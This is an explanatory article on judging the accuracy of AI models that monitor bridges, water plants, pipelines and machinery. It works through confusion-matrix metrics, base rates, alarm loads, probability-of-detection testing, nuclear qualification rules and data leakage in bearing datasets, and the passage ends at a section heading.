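# Accuracy and multi-dimensional validation of AI models that monitor safety-critical infrastructure

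## Infrastructure monitoring models and how they are scored

An infrastructure monitoring model turns sensor readings or images of a physical asset, such as a bridge, a pump or a water treatment plant, into a fault label, an anomaly score or an alarm. Developers fit the model to past or simulated data from the asset, then score it on data not used for fitting. They often advertise the result as a single number, the model's headline accuracy. The review *AI and Remote Sensing for Resilient and Sustainable Built Environments* (2025) lists a detector by Hajializadeh (2023) that used accelerometers on a moving train to classify simulated damage to a railway bridge with 100% accuracy. For attacks on the control system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady, *SRLR* (2025) reports an F1 score (a measure related to accuracy, defined below) of about 0.99 for one neural network.

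Whether a score of 99% justifies letting a model monitor a real bridge or water plant is disputed. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* that predictive accuracy "alone is insufficient", and that quantified uncertainty, consistency with physical laws, documentation and governance are also needed before anyone relies on a model in operation. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), writing at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, take the same position on critical applications that affect people's lives in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Kshirsagar applies it specifically to infrastructure monitoring in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*. They all favour multi-dimensional validation, which checks a model's fitness for a stated use on several separately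 reported properties.

Kshirsagar notes that for decades AI researchers treated benchmark performance as the primary measure of progress. The habit has some merit, because a single score on shared data is easy to reproduce and lets engineers compare two detectors directly. But some researchers now treat a near-perfect score as a sign that something is wrong with the model. *A generative adversarial network optimization method for damage detection and digital twinning* (2025) tested a model on measurements from the Z24 bridge, a standard benchmark, and took a classification accuracy close to 100% as a sign that the model was learning "fake unrealistic dynamics".

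### What the models watch, and what errors cost

Owners want continuous monitoring because inspectors see an asset only occasionally. *Quantum sensors could spot hidden damage in the thousands of US bridges* (Krasnok, 2026) reports that the United States has more than 624,000 highway bridges, 41,677 of them rated "poor", and describes inspections as snapshots. In Germany, corrosion, fatigue, heavier traffic and deferred investment have caused damage that could lead to bridge closures or collapses, according to Fraunhofer's *Reliable Bridge Monitoring* (2026).

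Accelerometers on a bridge record its vibration, and a model checks the recordings for the small changes that follow when a connection weakens or a member cracks. A missed fault can lead to collapse, while a false alarm needlessly sends out an inspection team and may close a railway line. Vibration models for rotating machines such as pumps and turbines work in much the same way. Missing a bearing fault can wreck the machine, and a false alarm stops a healthy one.

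Models that monitor water plants use data on levels, pressures, flows and the states of pumps and valves. Much of the research uses the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, a small working purification plant that treats about five gallons a minute in six stages, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). Its operators attacked it to produce test data. Some attacks were meant to overflow or drain tanks, and others to break pipes or stop filtration, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). An attacker who makes a tank's level reading falsely low can cause the pump to start and overflow a tank that was already full enough. A false alarm wastes an operator's time or shuts down treatment unnecessarily.

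Image models detect cracks in concrete and steel or defects in railway track. An undetected crack keeps growing under traffic, while a shadow misclassified as a crack leads to an unnecessary site visit or speed restriction. Grid models compare measured frequency, voltage and power flow with expected values. Missing an attack or a failing component can lead to a blackout, and a false alarm may prompt operators to disconnect working equipment.

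Models usually detect leaks from pressure and flow. CIWEM's *iDMA* describes a system at the English utility Sutton and East Surrey Water that compares expected with actual values at over 1,000 network sensors and sends an alarm to a 24-hour control room when they diverge. If a model misses a burst water main, water is lost and taps run dry, while a missed leak in an oil or gas pipeline can cause a spill or an explosion. A false alarm sends a crew to search for a leak that is not there. *Intelligent Distributed Optical Fiber Sensing in Transportation Infrastructures* (Gui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reviews another sensor suited to long assets, an optical fibre that measures temperature, strain and sound along its whole length.

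A missed fault can do more harm in infrastructure than in ordinary commercial uses. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), contrasts a bank, where a failed model may produce an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed control system may cut off power or water. False alarms do harm as they accumulate, because each one takes operators' time away from genuine alarms. At Northumbrian Water, which serves 2.7 million customers in north-east England, sensors trigger thousands of alarms a day, many of them genuine. Each control room operator handles around 45 an hour, with peaks of 200, against a recommended 30, according to Softwire, the company developing an AI system to rank them. An early version of the system cut alarm volumes by 75%, but that figure would be more informative with a count of any urgent alarms lost in the process.

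### From a sensor reading to an inspection

*An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (Yan, 2026) describes the whole chain from sensor to action and tests the detector on records from three bridges in service. One of them is KW51, a steel railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium, where engineers found damage and strengthened the connections of the diagonal members in 2019. Yan treats the strengthened bridge as the normal state and tests whether the model can recognise the earlier, deficient state.

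The software converts one minute of vibration from one accelerometer on the deck into a spectrogram, an image of 100 time steps by 200 frequency bins that shows how strongly the deck vibrated at each frequency. The bins are narrow (0.05 Hz) because the strengthening moved the bridge's natural frequencies by only 0.3% to 2.7%. The software then subtracts the minute's average vibration level. In a preliminary run without this step, the final score mostly reflected how hard the bridge was shaking (a correlation of 0.89), which depends on traffic and temperature.

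Next comes the prediction. Yan's detector uses principal component analysis, a linear method that here finds 810 recurring patterns in images from the normal state. It rebuilds the new image out of those patterns as well as it can. The rebuilt image is the model's estimate of how that minute would look on a normal bridge, and the residual is the observed image minus this estimate. Squaring the residual at each of the N = 20,000 pixels and averaging gives the anomaly score:

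e = (1/N) Σ (observedᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

A minute raises an alarm if its score exceeds a threshold. Yan sets the threshold at the median plus 2.5 standard deviations of the scores from a separate batch of normal minutes, which comes to 0.00055 for KW51. In Yan's design, the computer at the bridge then sends a short message to a regional hub, and the bridge moves up the list for inspection, with no one examining the steel until then.

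Other models classify damage directly from sensor data, without computing a residual. In the railway bridge example of *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025), a classifier receives the vibration from each train crossing and returns a confidence for every class of damage. This confidence replaces the anomaly score. Such a classifier needs examples of damage to learn from, and real ones are scarce, so its developers trained it on 10,000 simulated cases.

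The rates of false alarms and missed damage depend on where the alarm threshold is set. *Optimal Characteristics of Inspection Vehicle for Drive-by Bridge Inspection* (2025) sets it at the 90th percentile of scores from healthy samples, so about one healthy sample in ten will raise an alarm. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector for SWaT, uses the 99th percentile of its validation scores, which implies about one in a hundred, provided that later normal data resemble the earlier data. When the scores of healthy and damaged structures overlap, as they usually do, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. *Voltage-Based Unsupervised Learning Framework for Bridge Damage Detection* (2025) found such an overlap for a simulated 10% crack at mid-span, with an average accuracy of 81% from acceleration signals. Weather and traffic are a large part of the reason scores overlap. *Prediction certification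 cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) points out that they can change a structure's vibration signature more than moderate damage does.

On KW51, accepting false alarms on 5% of normal minutes instead of 1% raises the share of deficient minutes detected from 39% to 68%. The better setting depends on how much a missed fault and a wasted inspection cost the owner, neither of which is an input to the model.

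### The confusion matrix and the metrics built on it

A threshold sorts every test case into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The table gives Yan's counts for KW51 and for a second railway bridge, at Vänersborg in Sweden, where a member of the counterweight truss cracked while the bridge was opening in March 2023. Each case is one minute of data from one sensor.

| Cell | KW51 | Vänersborg |
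|---|---:|---:|
| True positive (TP): fault present, alarm | 1,963 | 9 |
| False negative (FN): fault present, no alarm | 3,587 | 391 |
| False positive (FP): no fault, alarm | 6 | 31 |
| True negative (TN): no fault, no alarm | 534 | 689 |

The common metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model labels correctly, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN). It comes to 41.0% for KW51 and 62.3% for Vänersborg.
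- The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or true positive rate, is the share of real faults flagged, TP / (TP + FN): 35.4% and 2.3%.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of normal cases flagged, FP / (FP + TN): 1.1% and 4.3%. Many papers report its complement, specificity.
- Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a real fault, TP / (TP + FP): 99.7% and 22.5%.
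- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate): 52.2% and 4.1%.

The detector had a higher accuracy at Vänersborg than at KW51, even though it missed almost all the faulty minutes at Vänersborg. The reason is that the two tests had different base rates, the share of cases in which a fault is really present. The deficient bridge supplied 91% of the test minutes at KW51, against 36% at Vänersborg. The high base rate at KW51 also explains much of the detector's very high precision there. The only figure above 99% that resembles a headline accuracy comes from Yan's third structure, the Chillon viaduct in Switzerland, where the detector labelled 4,113 of 4,136 minutes correctly. The viaduct was in normal operation throughout, with no documented damage.

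F1 is also incomplete, because it ignores true negatives. Yan also tested a neural network with 34.3 million parameters on KW51. Its F1 was higher than the linear method's (58.3% versus 52.2%), but it raised false alarms on 4.3% of normal minutes, about four times the linear method's rate.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear detector reaches 0.925 on KW51 and 0.620 at Vänersborg. But AUROC also includes thresholds with false alarm rates too high for any control room to accept. On KW51, the neural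 network's AUROC of 0.905 is close to the linear detector's, yet at a 1% false alarm rate it catches only 8.7% of deficient minutes, compared with 38.5% for the linear detector.

All of these figures also depend on what counts as a case. Yan argues that detecting the deficiency in a third of single minutes is enough to identify a deficient connection within minutes, since six sensors each produce a decision every minute. That is plausible if the misses are random, but less so if they cluster in particular traffic or weather. Averaging scores over each five-minute record completely separated the deficient and strengthened states, but the cut-off was chosen using the test data and only 18 records came from the strengthened bridge.

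### Test sets, verification and validation

A model can memorise its training data and then fail on anything new, which is known as overfitting. Developers therefore divide their data. Adel and colleagues describe the standard division into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose its settings, and a test set, unseen until the end, to estimate performance on new data. For KW51, Yan used 60% of the normal records for training, 20% for setting the threshold and 20% for testing, and kept each five-minute record whole so that no part of a test record appeared in training. Yan used all the records of the deficient bridge for testing.

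Water plant researchers usually split their data by time. The SWaT testbed ran normally for seven days and then for four days with attacks, and most studies train on the first period and test on the second. Scores on SWaT may still not be comparable, because the share of attack data varies between studies. In the test data that *SRLR* describes, about 12% of the time points fall under attack, while *PhaseNet++* combines 2,080 normal windows with 546 attack windows, an attack share of 21%. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a second Singapore testbed, for water distribution, with 127 sensors, 14 normal days and two days with attacks.

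In engineering, verification checks that developers built a system to its specification, while validation checks that the system meets the user's actual need. The "validation set" has little to do with validation in this sense. Adel and colleagues extend both terms to data, using validation for the question "is it the right data?" and verification for "is the data right?" If the user needs a certain level of accuracy, testing for that level is part of validation.

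For the Vänersborg bridge, Yan required a decision on each minute of data in well under five seconds on a small computer at the site. The linear detector averaged 59 milliseconds in an emulation of that computer, so it passed verification. But it could not tell the cracked bridge from the sound one, so it fails validation for an owner worried about fractures of this kind. The crack affected a single member, which came under load only during openings, and the detector did not use the bridge's sixteen strain gauges.

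The definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are not fully settled. In August 2026 the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on them when it published a draft on the subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Cunha and colleagues define validation as establishing that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose, and they call for more evidence when the consequences of using the model are greater. More uncertainty and less formal checking are acceptable for a model that helps researchers explore design ideas than for one that operators depend on in a safety-critical plant.

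## What an accuracy figure leaves out

A model's accuracy depends on its detection rate, its false alarm rate and the base rate of the data it meets. Write p for the base rate. Normal cases then make up a share 1 − p of the total, and the model labels them correctly except where it raises a false alarm. Faulty cases make up the remaining share p, and the model labels correctly the ones it detects. Adding the two parts gives:

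accuracy = (1 − p) × (1 − false alarm rate) + p × detection rate

When faults are rare, detecting them hardly affects accuracy. If one case in 10,000 is faulty, detecting every fault instead of none adds only 0.01 percentage points. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.9% adds about ten times as much. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) criticise the way researchers score bearing fault models, noting that a model that always answers "no fault" has an accuracy of 1 − p, where p is the proportion of cases that are faulty.

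### A worked example

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% processes 100,000 time windows, of which 10 are faulty. On average it flags 9.5 of the faulty windows and about 1,000 of the 99,990 normal ones. Its accuracy is 99.0%, but only 9.5 of its roughly 1,009 alarms are real, a precision of 0.94%. A model that never raises an alarm has a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it labels all the normal windows correctly.

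Precision follows from the same three quantities:

precision = p × detection rate / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

The table applies both formulas to this one detector at five base rates.

| Base rate | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Accuracy of a silent model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 50% |
| 12% | 98.5% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 64.6% | 49.0% | 99% |
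| 0.1% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 1.9% | 0.94% | 99.99% |

Accuracy rises slightly down the table, while the alarms become nearly useless. Never raising an alarm is more accurate than using the model once the base rate drops below false alarm rate / (false alarm rate + detection rate), which is 1.04% here.

Public test sets tend to belong in the upper rows, and working assets in the lower ones. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, which looks for cyberattacks on plants and grids. They note that attacks make up 12% of the samples in the SWaT water data, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.88. The five published detectors they ran on SWaT all scored above 0.75, which is not necessarily better than never raising an alarm. Lamberts and colleagues expect attacks to make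 up a smaller share of the data in real plants than in SWaT.

### Alarm load in the control room

The detector in the example classifies one window a minute, or 1,440 a day, and raises about 14 false alarms a day. A faulty window occurs about once a week.

Published guidance for process plants includes limits on how often alarms should occur. HPOG's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) summarises the limits in EEMUA 191, a widely used engineering guide to alarm systems. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable to an operator, one per five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) also sets a target of about one per ten minutes. The reasoning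 is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant respond.

The EEMUA target of one alarm per ten minutes allows 144 a day, and a single detector uses a tenth of that. The target covers every alarm that reaches the operator, so ten such detectors would use the whole allowance, and a hundred would produce an alarm a minute. A network as large as Sutton and East Surrey Water's, with over 1,000 sensors, would produce ten a minute if each sensor had such a detector. The limit recommended for operators at Northumbrian Water is 30 an hour, five times the EEMUA target, and IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust the figures to their own circumstances.

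The guidance also covers more than the average alarm rate. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, lists the principle that an alarm is justified only if it helps the operator and calls for a response set out in advance. A detector whose alarms are false 99 times in 100 fails that test however few it raises. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Alarms there arrived at 300 to 400 a day, not far above EEMUA's "manageable" rate of 288, and operators routinely ignored them.

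False alarms also come in clusters. A cold night or a heavy train can push several sensors over their thresholds at once, and more than ten alarms in ten minutes count as an alarm flood. An average of 14 false alarms a day may therefore mean almost none for most of a week, then about a hundred in one afternoon.

### What a miss costs

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, though they rarely cost an owner the same. Compared with a model that never raises an alarm, the detector in the worked example avoids 9.5 misses but raises 999.9 false alarms. It therefore saves the owner money only if a miss costs more than about 105 times as much as a false alarm (999.9 ÷ 9.5). If checking a false alarm costs £1,000, a missed window has to cost more than about £105,000. A bridge collapse would cost many times that, but a worn bearing in a spare pump would probably cost less.

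The same reasoning sets the alarm threshold. Measured in false alarms, the expected cost per window is:

cost = (1 − p) × false alarm rate + p × R × (1 − detection rate)

Lowering the threshold raises both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. This is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarm rate adds more than (1 − p) / (p × R) points of detection rate, where p is the fraction of windows that are faulty and R is the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm. On a smooth ROC curve, the best threshold is the point where the slope equals that number. With one faulty window in 10,000, the required slope is about 10 if a miss is as harmful as 1,000 false alarms, and about 1 if it is as harmful as 10,000. A model that outputs a probability of a fault should raise an alarm when the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + R). At R = 1,000 this threshold is only about 0.1%,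 which is sensible only if the model's probabilities are correct.

Yan's results for the KW51 railway bridge show how much the base rate matters. Loosening the threshold raised the detection rate by 29 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4, in a test where 91% of the minutes were deficient. At that base rate, the looser threshold is better if a miss is more than about a seventieth as bad as a false alarm, so almost any owner would choose it. If only one minute in 10,000 were deficient, it would be better only if a miss were more than about 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who tunes the threshold on test data without correcting for the base rate can easily end up with far too many alarms.

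Researchers disagree about which error deserves more weight. Vieira and colleagues regard a missed fault as significantly more costly than a false alarm in industrial maintenance. Lamberts and colleagues favour few false alarms because attacks are rare, and suggest F0.1, a variant of F1 that weights precision ten times as heavily as detection rate. The two views are compatible because the right weighting depends on the product p × R, and even costly misses can add little to the total cost if faults are rare enough. Neither weighting replaces estimating p and R for the specific asset, though both estimates will be rough.

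Owners can also make false alarms less disruptive. In *Leak Detection Study*, a report for the US pipeline safety regulator, Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) object to treating every alarm without a leak as a system failure. They describe an alarm as the start of a sequence in which staff confirm the leak before shutting down the line, and they suggest, among other things, running several independent detection systems. Suppose the detector in the example is paired with an equally good one whose errors are independent, and an alarm requires both to agree. The pair still catches 9 of the 10 faulty windows but raises only about 10 false alarms, so precision rises from under 1% to 47%. Full independence is unlikely in practice, because two vibration models on the same bridge will both react to frost. The errors of a vibration model and a strain gauge would probably be closer to independent.

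### Balanced accuracy, precision-recall curves and AUROC

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal cases labelled correctly. The detector in the example scores 97% and a model that never raises an alarm scores 50%, so the silent model no longer ranks higher. But the detector would score 97% whether one window in two were faulty or one in a million, so an operator can't tell from the score that most alarms are false. Balanced accuracy also fixes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. With 10 faulty windows and 99,990 normal ones, a single miss lowers the score as much as 9,999 false alarms do. Ordinary accuracy counts the two errors equally. If a miss is actually 500 times as bad as a false alarm for the owner, either score can rank two detectors in the wrong order.

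A precision-recall curve plots precision against detection rate as the threshold moves. It ignores true negatives, so many easy normal windows cannot raise it, and it shows what share of alarms an operator should expect to be real. But precision depends on the base rate of the test data. The detector in the table has a precision of 93% at SWaT's attack share and only 0.94% in the worked example. A reader can correct for this with the precision formula, but only if the paper gives a false alarm rate. A detector that always raises an alarm has a perfect detection rate, yet Lamberts and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the papers reporting a detection rate gave no measure of how the model handled normal data.

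Vieira and colleagues use AUROC because it depends on neither the base rate nor the choice of threshold. They compute it separately for each type of bearing fault and then average the results. Treating the fault types separately also lets their models report two faults in the same bearing. The average can hide a fault type that the model detects badly, so the separate values are worth reading.

The KW51 results showed that a detector can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate at strict thresholds. In the extreme case, a detector that catches nothing until its false alarm rate reaches 1%, and everything beyond that point, would have an AUROC of 0.99. If a model makes a decision every minute and the operator tolerates one false alarm a day, the false alarm rate must stay below 0.07%, and at that setting this detector would catch nothing. The detection rate at the highest false alarm rate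 the operator will accept is therefore more useful than the AUROC.

### Long faults and late alarms

All of these metrics count each window separately, but a leak or an attack lasts for many windows. In SWaT, one long attack supplies 63% of all attack samples. A detector that misses only that attack cannot have a detection rate above 37%, while one that catches only that attack scores 63%. Lamberts and colleagues tested a neural network that missed the long attack and so had a far lower detection rate than the other detectors, although it caught most of the remaining attacks. They saw no obvious link between an attack's length and its severity that would justify giving longer attacks more weight.

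Counting detected attacks instead of detected seconds removes the problem but makes long attacks easy to detect by chance. As a control, Lamberts and colleagues included a detector that raised alarms at random half the time. It even scored higher than two published detectors on the affiliation F1 score, a newer metric that takes account of timing. Another detector scored best on many of the metrics, but a plot of its alarms over time showed so many brief false alarms that the researchers judged it the least usable. Plotting the alarms takes almost no effort, and a paper that leaves out the plot is harder to trust.

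Detection delay matters because damage accumulates while a fault goes unnoticed. If one model flags only the first hour of a two-hour leak and another flags only the second, both have a per-minute detection rate of 50%, but with the second model the pipe leaks for an hour before anyone knows. Only 48 of the 609 papers in the review reported detection delay.

### Fault size and probability of detection

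A detection rate also averages over faults of different sizes, so it depends largely on the mix of sizes in the test set. Suppose a model finds 99% of 10 mm cracks and 40% of 2 mm cracks. Its detection rate is about 70% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 93% on one where nine tenths of the cracks are 10 mm.

Engineers in non-destructive testing, who look for flaws with methods such as ultrasound without damaging the part, deal with this by reporting a probability-of-detection (POD) curve. They inspect specimens containing flaws of known size, record a hit or a miss for each, and fit a curve that gives the chance of detection at every size. A common choice for a flaw of size a is:

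POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ ln a)))

Engineers estimate b₀ and b₁ from the data, then quote a90, the crack size at which the curve reaches 90%. A more cautious figure is a90/95, the crack size at which the lower 95% confidence limit of the curve reaches 90%. It is larger than a90 and shrinks towards it as the number of specimens grows. Unlike an accuracy figure, a90/95 can be compared with the crack size that would endanger the structure.

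A simpler demonstration uses flaws of one size and requires 29 detections in 29 trials. If the true probability of detection were 90%, the chance of detecting all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and any lower probability would make it smaller. A perfect result therefore shows a probability of detection of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 trials the chance is 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit. The demonstration fails if one flaw is missed, and a version that allows one miss needs 46 trials. At the same confidence, showing a probability of detection of at least 95% takes 59 detections without a miss, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

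By this standard, most tests of monitoring models are small. If the ten faulty windows in the worked example were ten separate faults and the model caught them all, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is at least 74%. SWaT contains 36 attacks, and its operators ran each one once, so detecting an attack shows, at the same confidence level, only that the model would detect that kind of attack at least 5% of the time. These calculations also assume independent trials. Yan's 5,550 deficient minutes at KW51 all come from one bridge in one deficient state, so they give a good estimate of how often the model would flag that deficiency but almost no information about how often it would flag any other.

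Estimating a false alarm rate also requires enough data. The six false alarms in 540 normal minutes at KW51 correspond to 16 a day for each sensor, but a true rate of 30 a day would also be compatible with that count. To show with 95% confidence that a model raises fewer than one false alarm a month, an owner has to run it for about three months without one.

### Qualifying inspection models for nuclear plants

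The nuclear industry has a procedure for deciding whether an inspection method is good enough, and has extended it to machine learning. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) published the guidance in 2021 as *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning*, and added it to the recommended practices listed in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026). Qualification bodies interviewed for *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* thought the existing framework was flexible enough for such models. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* covers similar topics for industries including shipping and offshore.

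Under the 2021 guidance, qualification starts from a description of the defects and a detection target, such as a crack of a given size. The vendor writes a technical justification, which sets out the evidence that the system can meet the target. In it, the vendor describes the algorithm, training data and software version, and justifies the choice of performance metric, such as a POD or ROC curve. The vendor must also estimate how confident one can be in the results, for example by training several models and comparing them. The model must be frozen before qualification so that inspectors use the version that passed. A second copy may keep learning from new inspections, but inspectors cannot use its results until that copy has also been qualified.

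The next step is a blind trial on data that the developers have not seen. ENIQ says that one possible pass mark is detecting every flaw at or above the target size. The trial can also include smaller flaws, to show how much margin the system has, and deliberately difficult ones. For a machine learning model, difficult flaws include types that were rare in its training data, even if a human inspector would spot them immediately.

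The pass mark is weaker than it sounds, since finding all of ten flaws shows only the 74% calculated above. For conventional methods, inspectors compensate with physical reasoning. If ultrasound finds the least favourable crack, they can argue that it will find easier ones. ENIQ expects the case for a machine learning system to rest more on experiments and less on physical reasoning, and says such systems may need additional test flaws. The number of flaws therefore seems to matter more for these models than for the methods they replace, but the guidance sets no minimum.

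How much a vendor must demonstrate depends on what the model does. If it selects the areas that a human analyst will examine, the analyst relies on it for all the others, so its qualification has to concentrate on detecting and locating flaws. Many infrastructure monitors work this way, since nobody inspects the steel until the model raises an alarm. ENIQ also recommends watching the false alarm rate closely in use. Because a component has far more sound areas than flawed ones, the first sign that a model is receiving unfamiliar data will probably be extra false alarms.

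Bridge and water plant owners cannot copy all of this, because nobody has 29 similar bridges with the same crack. Simulated flaws help, and the guidance accepts them if the vendor can justify them on physical grounds or by experiment.

### How pipeline operators rate leak detection

Pipelines are easier to test, because an operator can draw product out of the line and see whether the system notices. The industry also has an older set of criteria than most machine learning research. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice API 1130, which covers software that infers leaks from measurements such as pressure and flow, names four of them, as Shaw and colleagues describe in their 2012 study. They come from an earlier publication, API 1155, whose text moved into an annex of the 2007 edition according to comments on the study by API/AOPL (2012), the US oil and pipeline trade associations.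 In pipeline usage the terms mean the following:

- Sensitivity combines the size of leak that the system can detect with the time it takes to raise an alarm.
- Reliability concerns whether its decisions are right, and so covers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.
- Accuracy is how well it estimates the details of a leak, such as its location and flow rate.
- Robustness is its ability to keep working when instruments fail or operating conditions change.

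The four criteria separate what a headline accuracy figure combines, and they put first leak size and detection delay, which that figure leaves out. They also use "accuracy" and "sensitivity" differently from machine learning researchers, who mean the share of correct labels and the detection rate, so a vendor and a pipeline engineer can easily misunderstand each other over a data sheet.

US rules require leak detection software on single-phase hazardous liquid pipelines to follow API 1130, but they set no minimum leak size or detection rate. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard for tightness tests on underground fuel tanks and their pipes is stricter. A test must detect a leak of 0.10 gallons an hour with a probability of at least 95%, and give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. The number of false alarms to expect also depends on how often the test runs. At a 5% rate,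 a yearly test would give one false alarm every twenty years on average, while a monitor that made a decision every minute would give 72 a day.

Shaw, Dutta-Roy and Rose (2017), in *Improving Leak Detection System Design, Redundancy and Accuracy*, doubt that one minimum could suit every pipeline. They ask operators to justify a target based on each line's risk and then check that the installed system meets it. They also recommend combining periodic inspection for tiny leaks, software for medium-sized leaks, and simple pressure and flow monitoring for ruptures. The software's limits are largely physical, because meter errors grow with the flow. If the software cannot detect a loss below 1% of the flow, a line carrying 100,000 barrels a day can lose almost 1,000 barrels a day without an alarm.

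Without a fixed minimum, operators can choose an easy one, and their systems are hard to compare. Oil & Gas Journal's *Method gives realistic analysis of leak-detection systems* (2005) criticized the lack of a consistent way to assess these systems and proposed performance maps in place of a single smallest-leak figure. To make a map, an engineer adds a wide range of artificial leaks to recorded data from the pipeline, runs the detection system on the altered recordings and plots how likely it is to find each kind of leak. The recordings already contain real meter noise and changes in operation. Running the system on the unaltered recordings can also give the false alarm rate, if the pipeline was not leaking at the time.

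## How test design inflates scores

Even a suitable metric misleads if the test is easier than the real task. One common cause is data leakage, which raises the test score because training and test data share information that the model will not have in use. In a medical example from Vieira and colleagues, a model predicts high blood pressure from a record of the patient's blood pressure drugs. They cite a count of at least 294 affected papers in 17 scientific fields.

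Leakage can occur when researchers scale their data using averages from the whole dataset or use test scores to choose between models. In bearing diagnosis, it comes mostly from how they divide recordings between training and testing.

### Splitting bearing recordings

Bearing datasets consist of vibration recordings, many of them about ten seconds long, from healthy and damaged bearings on a test rig. Researchers cut the recordings into shorter windows and then have to decide which windows to train on and which to keep for testing. They have several options:

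- In a split by segment, windows from one recording go to both sides. The windows need not overlap, but they come from the same bearing in the same run, seconds apart.
- In a split by repetition, the rig runs the same bearing several times at the same settings, and some of the runs go to the test set.
- In a split by operating condition, the model trains on a bearing at some loads or speeds and meets the same bearing at others in the test.
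- In a split by bearing, all recordings of one physical bearing go to the same side.

Only a split by bearing tests the model on bearings that were not in its training data. With any of the other splits, the model can score well by recognising individual bearings. Each bearing has its own vibration signature, and in most of these datasets each has only one label, so recognising the bearing is enough to predict the label.

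Vieira and colleagues used simulated data to show that testing on bearings from the training set inflates scores. They gave each of 48 bearings, half of them faulty, one strong feature unique to that bearing and three weaker features that depend on the fault. They calculated that the weaker features allow at most 90.3% accuracy. When the test used bearings from the training set, a logistic regression model scored above that limit, which it could do only by memorising bearings. A small decision tree scored lower than the regression model on this test, but higher on unseen bearings once the training set had four or more bearings.

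### The same model on different test bearings

In several earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% when a stricter split replaced a conventional one. But holding bearings back for testing leaves fewer to train on, so the drop might mean only that the model was worse, not that the first score was inflated.

Vieira and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network once and changing only the test data. On the Paderborn University dataset, for example, they trained it on the first 75% of each recording from 15 of the 20 repeated runs and three of the four operating conditions. They could then test the same network on the rest of those recordings, the other runs, the fourth condition, or bearings not used in training. The table gives the average AUROC with raw vibration as the input, where guessing would score 50%.

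| Test data | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unseen bearings | 87.3% | 54.3% | 63.2% |
| Training bearings, new condition | 90.2% | 86.9% | 100.0% |
| Training bearings, repeated run | – | 98.6% | – |
| Remainder of the training recordings | 99.9% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

On the Paderborn data, the same network scores either almost perfectly or barely better than guessing, depending on the test. The Case Western result is weaker evidence because each network trained on only three recordings, and the unseen bearings also had a different fault size, which may explain part of the drop. In the Ottawa data, the "new condition" is a more severe fault, and the gain is small partly because only the severe-fault recordings in that test came from bearings used in training.

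For a fourth dataset, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, the researchers report results only with a split by bearing. Their best model reached an AUROC of 80.5%. With tuned models and the same kind of split, the best results on the other three datasets were 93.1% for Ottawa, 85.1% for Case Western and 79.6% for Paderborn.

The false alarm rates behind these respectable figures are poor. To detect 90% of inner-race faults (damage to the bearing's inner ring), the best Ottawa model raised false alarms on 6.5% of the other windows. At one decision a minute, that would be 94 false alarms a day from a single bearing. The corresponding rates were 24% for Paderborn and 27% for Case Western, and rates were higher for most other fault types.

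### More bearings, and simpler models

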